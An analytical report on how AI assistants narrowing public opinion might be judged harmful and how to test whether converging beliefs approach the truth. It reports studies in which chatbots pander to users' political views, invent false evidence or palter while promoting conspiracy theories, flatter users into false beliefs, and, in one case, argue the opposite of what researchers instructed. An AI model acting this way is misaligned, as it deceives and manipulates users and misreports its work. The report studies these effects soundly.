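
For claims about whole populations, a more serious objection is that capabilities belong to individuals, yet some, such as assembly and political speech, require other people. A person who is free to dissent but can't find another dissenter has lost something that a test of her own abilities would miss. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns replies that we can hold that only individuals matter morally without assuming they live independently of groups. On her view, when a minority shrinks, the change matters because of what its remaining members can no longer do. On this view, the assessor should also find out whether people with rare opinions can still meet one another.

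Rights give a narrower standard. In a human rights impact assessment, a company or public body works out whose rights a project might affect and what it must change to protect them. Rights set a minimum, and a change is harmful if it pushes anyone below it, whatever it does for everybody else. Nussbaum (2005) treats capabilities similarly, proposing a set of basic entitlements, "similar to human rights", as a minimum of what justice requires. An assessor would need separate figures for each group on whether people can still vote, speak, associate and get information, because a national average can hide a group that has been shut out.

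The main weakness of a rights-based standard is that a society can be harmed without anyone's rights being violated. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 documents, cites the possibility that many subtle manipulations in political messages could together change an election's result without violating any individual's rights. It also cites research in which fake online content lowers trust in general without directly harming any one person.

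The strength of this objection depends on what it takes to have a right. Nussbaum contrasts the constitution of the United States, which mostly forbids the state to interfere, with India's, which states many rights affirmatively. Lawyers have usually read the Indian wording as also covering obstacles created by private parties. Nussbaum holds that people have a right to political participation only when they are actually able to participate. On that view, voters whom someone has manipulated on a large scale may lack the right even if the law grants it. This broader reading covers more harms to society, but it is harder to apply consistently. As Nussbaum notes, people disagree about whether rights belong to groups as well as individuals, and about whether they are limits on what anyone may do or goals to promote.

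### Standards about process and power

Under a standard of fair procedure, a change is acceptable if it came about through processes that people could take part in and contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* lists three conditions for decisions by public authorities, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The authorities must give reasons that the public can debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies must hear the objections.

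Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, explain why this matters to people who dislike the outcome. Everyone understands a majority vote, so a person who watched the vote and lost has a strong but not decisive reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali also value how arguing with opponents can change people's preferences. An assessor who uses this standard needs opinion surveys less than records of who chose the assistant's default answers, what reasons they published, who objected, and what happened next.

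The difficulty is that opinion narrowed through millions of separate conversations without anyone deciding that it should, so there is no vote to inspect and no identifiable losing side. The best reply is that the company made decisions that influenced those conversations, such as how the assistant handles disputed questions, and people can contest those decisions. Even so, they may not be able to trace an answer back to a decision. Lazar and Manuali compare a voting rule, which anyone can check, with a language model that writes a statement on behalf of a group. The model might write a different statement if it were run again, and nobody can inspect how it reached the first. In one experiment they discuss, 84% of participants said that a statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder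 to please if the statement decided anything important.

They also criticise systems in which a model stands in for a voter, because the voter never meets anyone who disagrees. A related doubt applies to the narrowing of opinion in the survey. If it happened because citizens argued with one another, each side had a chance to persuade the other. A citizen who talks alone with an assistant can change her mind for good reasons, but her opponents learn nothing from her.

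Pettit's main concern is domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. He still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. On this standard, a company that could change how an assistant answers political questions for most of a country, without anyone else's consent, does wrong by holding that power unchecked, even if it never uses it.

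Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes this case about the algorithms behind social media and advertising. The makers can use these algorithms at their discretion to shape what people do and think, and users have few ways to hold them to account. The figure of 18 is therefore almost irrelevant, because the company would have had the same power if the spread had stayed at 24. The assessor instead needs to know how easily users can switch to a rival, and who can order or stop a change in the answers.

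One counter-argument is that an algorithm has no will, so it can't dominate anybody. Hamilton attributes this to the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could even reduce domination under the right conditions. But they also say that a bank's customers must be able to challenge its lending algorithm, so that it doesn't simply carry out the will of its creators. This concedes that the creators can hold power over customers through the algorithm. The distinction between an algorithm and the will behind it also explains why an unintended pull towards the centre isn't itself a wrong. For Pettit, interference has to be a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's choices, so a person who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on the train hasn't interfered with you.

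Other critics say that the standard condemns too much, since parents also have great power over children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that family life is valuable as a whole, but that children's rights still improved it by limiting parents' power. It accepts that non-domination is one good among several. The standard also doesn't rule out all influence. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over her, but she controls it. A user who tells an assistant to argue against her opinions, and can cancel the instruction, likewise controls the assistant's influence over her.

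### Whom lost diversity harms

Under a diversity standard, a change is harmful if it narrows the range of beliefs, values or expressions in a population. Some people value that range because it helps a society find good ideas and catch mistakes, while others value it for its own sake. Either way, an assessor needs a measure of variety and a reason for choosing it. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that a model can use a wide vocabulary and still say much the same thing each time, so someone has to state which differences matter.

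Rios-Sialer argues that homogenization harms minorities first and then everyone. Like Sourati and colleagues, Rios-Sialer attributes it to skewed training data and models' tendency to repeat common patterns, but adds that later safety training narrows the output further. Models harm minorities by amplifying bias against them and leaving out their stories. Everyone else is harmed too, because people at the margins have long been a source of creative work and rare cases are often the most informative. "Each individual narrowing looks small", but the losses accumulate until people find it harder to imagine alternatives.

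In the paper's experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to write a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening of the story made the nurse a man, same-sex relationships became more common. The model sometimes made the nurse female even when the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner". This shows a narrow default in one model on one prompt. Because the experiment doesn't show effects on readers, the claims about who is harmed depend on the other research and theory the paper cites.

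The argument also needs to account for free choice. If every writer who uses a chatbot has considered the alternatives and prefers the default story, it is unclear who could complain, and users may even be better off. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises a study in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) warns of the same pattern in schools, where essays can improve while becoming more alike, and teachers who mark only quality won't notice the convergence.

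An invented example shows how such choices can cause harm. Ten laboratories are looking for a cure. Each has its own approach, with an independent 20% chance of success. An AI system offers all of them the same approach, which has a 30% chance, and laboratories that use it succeed or fail together. Each laboratory improves its own chance by switching, so each has a good reason to do so. The chance that at least one finds the cure changes as follows:

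- If none switch, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.
- If five switch, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁵, or about 77%.
- If nine switch, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.
- If all ten switch, it is 30%.

The patients are harmed without having chosen anything. The laboratories' free choice is a reply only to a complaint from the laboratories. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a result about shared algorithms that has the same structure. Children who inherit a narrower range of ideas didn't choose that either, nor did the last few holders of a view who find nobody left to discuss it with.

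This argument fails if nobody depends on the variety. If ten households come to like the same music and nobody is worse off, only someone who values diversity for its own sake can object. That person must believe that the world can become worse without becoming worse for anyone, which welfarists deny. A possible example is a language that dies out because all its speakers choose to raise their children in another one. Many people would regret that, but it is hard to tell whether they would regret the loss of diversity itself or the loss of the songs and knowledge that went with the language.

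Rios-Sialer's claim that homogenization impoverishes everyone is therefore too broad. It is convincing where somebody relies on the benefits of variety. Even there, more variety isn't always better. If only one laboratory switches to the AI's approach, the chance of a cure rises slightly, to about 91%, because the country gains a better approach and loses only one of ten.

*Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which found that AI use had a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect. The effect was stronger when the task restricted the subject than when it was open-ended. The paper also describes a study of real GPT use that found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions, although diversity rose in some periods. A small effect does little harm while many independent approaches remain, but more when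 few are left. In the laboratory example, the first five switches together reduce the result by about 12 percentage points, and the tenth alone reduces it by 14.

### Six verdicts on one survey

The survey figures alone aren't enough to reach any of the six verdicts. Suppose also that one company supplies the assistant that four-fifths of adults use. The company chooses the default answers, publishes no reasons and hears no appeals, and users have no competing assistant to switch to. Nobody has measured how users' lives have changed or reported a violation of rights.

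| Standard | Verdict on the fall from 24 to 18 | Further fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | No harm shown | Users' lives are going worse than they would have without the assistant |
| Capabilities | No harm shown | People can no longer find, understand or safely voice an unpopular view |
| Rights | No harm shown | The assistant gives one group false information about how to vote |
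| Fair procedure | Unacceptable | The company had published its reasons, and an independent body could have overruled it |
| Freedom from domination | Unacceptable, even if the spread had stayed at 24 | Users could easily leave, and a court or regulator could stop the company from steering answers |
| Diversity | Probably harmful | Most of the lost variety was error, or nobody relied on it |

A lack of evidence of harm is not enough for the assistant to pass, because a developer who claims it is safe has to show that the condition holds. The safety case is therefore incomplete on the first three standards. A critic who wants to prove harm has equally little evidence.

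Better data would settle some of these disagreements but not others. If the company restored the spread to 24 by giving its users different political leanings at random, the diversity figure would recover completely, but the company would have exercised exactly the power that Pettit objects to. If an independent regulator took control of the assistant's defaults, held open hearings and chose answers that narrowed opinion further, the procedure would be fair and domination would decrease, but diversity would fall.

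Fair procedure can also conflict with rights, because a majority may decide openly and by the rules to keep a minority's views out of the assistant. Hamilton argues similarly against basing AI regulation on a community's moral standards, which may violate some members' freedom. Judging by welfare can also give conflicting answers, as with the laboratories, where what is best for each laboratory is worse for patients.

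Jha and colleagues describe a conflict that developers already face. A chatbot that flatters users can trap them in false beliefs, so a developer might train it to push back more firmly on, say, a pseudoscientific theory. Users may end up better informed, but people who worry about concentration of power can object that AI systems and their developers have gained the ability to override what users believe. Measuring users' beliefs more accurately wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept the measurements.

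### Floors, thresholds and directions

Each of the six standards can take different forms, not all of which suit a claim that must pass or fail. A floor is a minimum that every person must have, and gains to other people can't make up for a shortfall. A threshold is a value of a measured quantity at which the verdict changes, and it may apply only to the population as a whole, as with a spread of 20. A direction specifies which way is better without setting a cutoff. Nussbaum uses "threshold" for a level owed to each person, which this report calls a floor.

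Suppose the assistant raises life satisfaction by 2 points for 95 of every 100 people and lowers it by 20 points for the other 5. The average rises by 0.9 points, so welfare has moved in the right direction and the assistant would meet a threshold that forbids a fall in the average. If the 5 now live below a decent minimum, the assistant fails a floor that requires everyone to have at least that minimum.

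A floor also leaves out much of what happens above it. Axelsen and Nielsen explain that theories of sufficiency pair the claim that it is especially important to bring people above some level with a negative claim about what lies above it. On strict versions, differences above that level have no weight. Nussbaum accepts part of this limitation in *Creating Capabilities*, where she declines to assess the overall quality of life in a society. By contrast, she describes the use of capabilities in the United Nations' Human Development Reports as "comparative merely". The reports rank countries on matters such as health and education without saying what level a just society owes its citizens. In a later lecture, Nussbaum (2014) considers whether a list of entitlements up to a set level should also be aspirational.

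A safety case needs a limit, so a direction can't serve as its acceptability criterion. A developer could turn a direction into a limit by promising that things will be no worse than under some baseline. That would give a pass or a fail, but it would also bring back the dispute about which baseline to use. Directions are more useful for reporting progress after a system has passed.

Floors fit a pass-or-fail claim best in principle, but they are hard to verify across a population. Jha and colleagues observe that it is often easier to check that a system performs a fixed task than to check that it avoids every way of going wrong. If assessors test 1,000 randomly chosen adults and find nobody below the floor, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of adults are below it. In a country of 40 million adults, that could be 120,000 people. In practice, the developer will have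 to claim that no more than a stated share of adults fall below the floor, and someone will have to defend that share.

Floors for fair procedure and freedom from domination are easier to check because they concern a small number of arrangements. An assessor can find out whether an appeal body exists, whether it can overrule the company, and whether it ever has. The last question matters most, since a right of appeal, like a right to vote, can be nominal. Non-domination comes in degrees, so it could also serve as a direction instead of a floor, though the philosopher Rainer Forst has suggested treating it as a constraint that other goods can't outweigh.

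A threshold is a suitable standard for diversity if the number is based on what the diversity is for. If the country wants at least a 75% chance of a cure, no more than five of the ten laboratories can switch, because a sixth would lower the chance to about 71%. Nobody has a comparable model linking the spread of a country's opinions to something its people need, which is why the developer could call its limit of 20 arbitrary. A better-founded safety case would limit the share of adults who can't find and explain an argument against the popular view, and would require an appeal body with the power to change the assistant's answers. It would include a yearly report of the spread of opinions, but passing wouldn't depend on it.

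## Testing whether converging beliefs are getting closer to the truth

Some survey questions have checkable answers, such as what share of a country's electricity comes from wind or whether a vaccine causes a disease. Convergence is easier to judge on these questions because people who disagree about welfare, rights and diversity can usually agree that true beliefs are better than false ones. But neither the spread of opinion nor the accuracy of individuals is enough to show whether people are converging on the truth.

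### How individuals can improve while the crowd gets worse

Suppose wind supplies 50% of a country's electricity and four people guess 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. All four are wrong, but the average of their guesses is right. The social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem relates the errors of individual guesses to the error of their average.

To derive it, let *x* be one person's guess, *c* the average of all the guesses and *θ* the truth. Each person's error has two parts:

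*x* − *θ* = (*x* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*)

Squaring this gives the two squared parts plus a cross term, 2(*x* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*). Averaged over everyone, the cross term is zero, because the guesses above the average exactly balance those below it. That leaves:

average of (*x* − *θ*)² = average of (*x* − *c*)² + (*c* − *θ*)²

The left side is the average individual error. On the right, the first term is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation that analysts tracked in the invented country, and the last term is the crowd's error. So the crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the variance.

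Now suppose the four people start using an AI assistant and their guesses converge, in one of two ways.

| Guesses | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 (before) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 58, 60, 60, 62 | 102 | 2 | 100 |
| 48, 50, 50, 52 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the assistant's answer is about 60. Two people are now much closer to the truth, nobody is further from it, and the average individual error has fallen by four-fifths, so an assessor who checked people one at a time would report a clear improvement. But the average guess has moved from 50, which was correct, to 60. In the third row, the assistant's answer is about 50, and the average guess is still correct. The variance falls from 500 to 2 in both rows, so it can't show whether the average guess has stayed correct.

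The theorem implies that the crowd's estimate improves only if individuals' average squared error falls by more than the variance does. In the second row, individuals' average squared error fell by 398 while the variance fell by 498, so the crowd's squared error rose by 100. In the invented country, the standard deviation fell from 24 to 18, so the variance fell from 576 to 324. If the survey had asked a checkable question, individuals' average squared error would need to fall by more than 252 for the country's average view to be closer to the truth.

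Small shifts have the same effect and are harder to notice. Burn-Murdoch's simulation gave a chatbot's answer a weight of 20%. If each of the four people moves 20% of the way towards an answer of 60, their guesses become 28, 44, 60 and 76. The average individual error falls from 500 to 324, while the crowd's error rises from 0 to 4. If the assistant's answer had been exactly right, the individual error would have fallen to 320, so data on individuals would barely distinguish a correct assistant from one that is 10 points out.

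Which error matters depends on what people do with their beliefs. If each patient chooses her own dose of a medicine, nobody averages the choices, so the second row is much better than the first. If a committee averages its members' forecasts, the first row is better. Real crowds are rarely exactly right on average. If the four people had guessed 40, 60, 80 and 100, the crowd's error would have been 400, and converging on 60 would have reduced both the crowd's error and the average individual error.

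People have read more into the theorem than it contains. In *Making the Difference*, Page infers that diversity matters just as much as accuracy in prediction. The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that he has only rearranged the bias–variance decomposition, a standard identity in statistics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. Both objections are fair. If the guesses 48, 50, 50 and 52 spread out to 38, 50, 50 and 62, the variance rises from 2 to 72, but the average individual squared error also rises by 70, so the crowd's error doesn't change.

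An assessor needs the theorem only to track how individual errors and the spread of guesses determine the group's error, and it is reliable for that. The exact subtraction applies to squared error, but *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that a related result holds for any strictly convex measure of error, which roughly means that each further point of error adds more to the measure than the last. Under any such measure, the average guess has a lower expected error than a guess picked at random.

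### Errors that people share

The average of people's guesses is accurate when their mistakes cancel out. *The Logic of Diversity* describes classroom experiments in which students guess how many jelly beans are in a jar, and their average is quite reliably closer to the true number than the individual guesses. The usual explanation is that the guesses are independent and unbiased. A widely used AI assistant can undermine both conditions.

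Page's slides divide the expected squared error of a crowd of *n* people into three parts:

*B*² + Var/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Cov

*B* is the bias people share, Var is the typical variance of one person's error, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two people tend to err in the same direction. Adding people shrinks the middle term towards zero but doesn't change the bias, and if Cov is positive, the last term grows towards Cov.

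If there is no bias and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*, the formula simplifies. The crowd does as well as a smaller number of fully independent people, which is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.1, the opinions of 1,000 people count as about 10 independent ones (1,000/100.9). The opinions of a million people also count as about 10, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/*r*.

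Even a modest influence can create such a correlation. Suppose people's errors are independent until everyone moves 20% of the way towards one assistant's answer, and the assistant's errors are typically as large as a person's. The correlation between two users' errors is then 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, so a crowd of any size counts as at most 17 independent people. A more accurate assistant does less damage but still imposes a limit. If its errors are a third as large as a person's, the maximum is about 145.

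Testing whether AI users' errors are correlated requires many questions with known answers, because the spread of answers to one question doesn't show whether users tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. The result also needs a baseline, because people's errors were never independent, even before AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that a similar narrowing happens without AI when writers read the same sources or rely on Google's top results, although AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. It adds that software for detecting AI text wouldn't help. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films and then write the article herself, so the software would have no AI text to detect even though the list came from a chatbot.

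### When agreement is evidence

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. The majority of 101 voters is then right about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding voters therefore helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

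The same arithmetic shows how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose ten people, each right 60% of the time, all give the same answer to a question whose two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If they all repeated the answer of an assistant that is right 60% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

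But if the assistant is right 99% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are 99 to 1, better than ten independent people could do. This is the best argument for convergence on expert opinion, but it depends on the assistant's accuracy, which we can't infer from its users' agreement.

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a scientific consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He looks for three signs: the scientists apply the same standards of evidence, their agreement rests on varied lines of evidence, and it extends across different social groups, such as people from several countries or with opposed political views.

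A popular AI assistant makes the second and third signs less reliable. If people in every group have asked the same assistant, their agreement shows how widely the assistant is used, and a hundred citations of its answer count as one line of evidence. An assessor applying Miller's test should therefore ask people how they came to hold the belief.

### Scoring beliefs against later answers

The most direct test is to record what people believe about questions that nobody can answer yet, then compare those beliefs with the outcomes. An assessor could ask users and non-users of an assistant what inflation will be next year, whether a bill will pass and whether a drug trial will succeed. Once the outcomes are known, the assessor calculates the average individual error, the variance and the crowd's error for each group. The test can take years, however, and the questions that are answered soon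 may not resemble the rest. An assistant that is excellent on next year's inflation might still be poor on the causes of a disease that scientists will argue about for decades.

The test also fails if the people who decide which answers are correct rely on the AI system being tested. Fact-checkers and journalists use chatbots too, and if a chatbot gives them and the public the same mistake, the public's false belief will look accurate.

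Scoring the assistant's answers one at a time is quicker but doesn't show what happens to the population's beliefs. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a fault they call consensus illusion, in which an answer covers only a narrow range of views and gives the false impression that almost everyone agrees. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, as when a chatbot correctly describes the leading theory about an illness but leaves out a serious rival.

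Li and colleagues also suggest that accuracy can create a risk, because people check a system less when it seems more authoritative, so its remaining errors may spread further. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the effect experimentally. Variety can't substitute for accuracy either, because the comparison of chatbots with Google search counted false claims towards variety.

### Changing the evidence

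A second test can be done right away. If people's beliefs follow the evidence, giving them new evidence should change their beliefs, and taking it away should reverse the change. Researchers have run a series of experiments like this on conspiracy theories.

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

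Later variants changed the instructions and the framing to find out why the conversations worked. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarises these variants as showing that the key ingredient was relevant facts and evidence. The conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

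That study tested what happens when there are few facts to give. The researchers recruited 472 Americans with conspiratorial views of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump within 11 days of the event, and later 1,042 with conspiratorial views of the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. They randomly assigned participants to discuss their theory with a language model that argued against it, read a list of known facts, or talk to the model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated one in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than the list of facts.

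People seem to have been responding to the state of the evidence. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, and compared with older theories, the model argued less from facts and more from the need for caution when little is known. Belief in a plot fell, but trust in the official explanation did not rise significantly, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet. But after the Kirk assassination, when officials had released more information, trust in their account rose by about 5 points compared with the unrelated conversation.

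The follow-ups are harder to interpret. When a gunman was found on Trump's property two months later, participants who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the incident. A month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 of the participants about a shooting at a Michigan church. The conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

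Changes like these may reflect a general drop in suspicion, because a conversation about one shooting contains no evidence about another. People who have become less suspicious will also be slower to accept a conspiracy theory that is true. An assessor who uses this test should therefore include some theories that turned out to be correct and check that belief in those goes up.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reveals a more basic weakness in the test. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued either for or against it. The experiments measured how much participants' belief changed, in points out of 100.

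| Language model | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The theories were overwhelmingly false, yet in most versions people moved about as far towards them as away from them. Standard GPT-4o invented evidence, and 23% of its claims in favour of the theories were false. Participants rated the models that promoted theories as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them. People who change their minds when they see evidence may be responding to anything that looks like evidence. To pass this test, people's beliefs have to shift more in response to true evidence than to false evidence,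 so the assessor has to supply both kinds.

Even then, checking individual claims isn't enough. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the share of its claims for the theories that were false to 6%. It also reduced the conversations' effect on belief by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. Some conversations still persuaded people with selected true facts, a tactic known as paltering. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

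One remedy was technical. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points. Correcting the false claims also worked. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted them, and belief ended about 6 points below where it had started. However, every participant received the correction immediately, which is unlikely outside an experiment.

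The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, arguments for a theory increased that share by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant, although private belief rose by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading a claim than about believing it. An assessor who tracked opinion through public posts would have seen it moving towards the truth, even though many people were privately moving away from it.

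### Comparing users of different chatbots

An assessor can also compare people who use chatbots from different companies. If the groups reach the same answer to a factual question, a mistake that only one company made can't explain the agreement. If they reach different answers, at least one group is wrong. People often choose a chatbot that suits their politics, so the assessor should assign chatbots at random, as Costello and colleagues did in their fourth experiment.

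The comparison is weak if the companies' models share errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models the same open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different companies' models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models wrote 1,250 answers, most of which described time as either a river or a weaver. The researchers couldn't determine the cause, but suggest that the companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote.

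These requests had no correct answers, so the study showed that models share habits, not that they share mistakes. If their errors were correlated at 0.5, agreement among five companies' models would count as only about 1.7 independent opinions (5/3). *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) treats variety among models as a protection, but that protection depends on how independent the models are.

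Chatbots' political leanings overlap too, though less completely. Grok stood apart from the other chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's test, but it leaned left more often than not in a later Washington Post test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. In the later test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

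All of this assumes that a chatbot tells everyone the same thing. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Pandering* by auditing ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok. They had a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five sets of political views, from far left to far right. Each simulated user argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in one of three tones, and they ran every combination 100 times. After each argument, they asked the chatbot the same factual questions in the same session.

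The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they recommended different news sources to different users. The effect on factual answers depended on the subject. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied this to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users but to only about 60–70% of far-right users. Grok's denials fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for far-right users. Neither chatbot changed its answers much on the cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

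This suggests a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The number of illegal votes in 2020 doesn't depend on who is asking, so an assessor can ask a chatbot the same factual question while posing as many different users and compare the answers. Differences in tone are less serious than differences in substance, and some of the hedged replies, such as one that there was "no credible evidence of widespread fraud", were accurate. A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer would also pass, so the test only detects answers that change with the user.

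The audit probably overstates the problem, because its simulated users stated their politics more clearly than most people do. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* raises the same concern about real conversations, describing a study in which 38 people talked with a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers distinguished between a chatbot that agrees too readily and one that mirrors its user's values and political views.

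A chatbot that tells each side what it wants to hear would keep opinion varied, and a developer could cite the unchanged spread of opinion as proof of safety. But on questions with checkable answers, some of that variety would be errors the chatbot had reinforced.

### Whether correct minorities survive

When a population's beliefs converge, correct minority views may disappear along with mistaken ones. An assessor can test for this by choosing factual questions on which experts have established an unpopular answer and checking each year how many people still believe it. The assessor should also check whether AI assistants give that answer to people who have never heard of it and so can't ask for it by name.

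This test's weakness is that it covers only minorities already known to be right. In 1940 most geologists rejected continental drift, so an assessor who relied on the experts of the day would have counted its supporters as mistaken. Protecting any minority view that has evidence behind it would be safer, though this would also protect some false views.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models how a minority's information can get lost. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased signal about the truth and repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds back a summary, which people include in their averages. In the long run, everyone comes to hold the same belief.

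The researchers define the learning gap as the distance between this consensus and the simple average of all the original signals, which is the best estimate anyone could have made. For example, if the original signals were 20, 40, 60 and 80, the best estimate is 50. A consensus that gives the last person double weight is 56, so the learning gap is 6.

An AI system can shrink or widen the gap between shared beliefs and the truth, depending on whose beliefs dominate its training data and how fast it updates. A system that retrains quickly learns from beliefs it has already influenced and amplifies their distortions. Above a certain speed, no single weighting of the training data improves learning across the range of societies in the model. Giving extra weight to a minority's beliefs can help when groups are moderately segregated but can make learning worse when they are highly segregated.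 Using separate systems for separate topics or communities improved learning in every case, and replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic.

These results come from a simple model in which people average opinions mechanically and receive no new evidence after the start. In reality, people soon correct a system that misstates a train timetable. The model is a better guide to questions where new evidence arrives slowly.

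### Models of knowledge collapse

Other models are about whether people will keep producing knowledge at all. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates people who can learn by traditional methods or through a cheaper AI system whose output leans towards the centre of what is known. He later defined knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing" of "the set of information available to humans" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In the simulation's default case, making AI-generated content 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

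"Truth" here means the whole range of knowledge, including its rare parts, so the public can be far from it without believing anything false. The figure depends on the assumptions Peterson chose and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines how AI advice affects the effort people put into learning. A good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. People who study a subject usually acquire both together, and some of the general knowledge they gain becomes available to everyone. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person benefits from the advice, but the shared stock of general knowledge stops growing and then shrinks.

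If people cut their effort sharply enough and the agent's advice is accurate enough, the model ends in a state with no general knowledge. As the agent becomes more accurate, welfare can therefore rise at first and then fall. The researchers suggest deliberately making the advice less precise. They also find that better sharing of what people have learned always helps.

Most criticism targets the model's assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the collapse depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which the original paper doesn't measure. It also argues that making AI deliberately imprecise is politically and competitively infeasible, and objects that the model's AI can't create general knowledge. An extension of the model partly answers this last objection by letting AI generate some useful data without human effort. General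 knowledge then settles at a low level instead of vanishing, unless the data can fully replace what people produce. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

The real-world evidence is suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found that activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Fewer questions on a forum could mean that programmers are learning less, or only that they no longer need to ask easy questions there.

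Rogers' paradox suggests also looking at whether people still check their beliefs against the world. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but the more people copy, the fewer check, and in the end the population does no better than if everyone had learned alone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people could also copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained unless people could reject the AI's answer and relearn for themselves after a failure.

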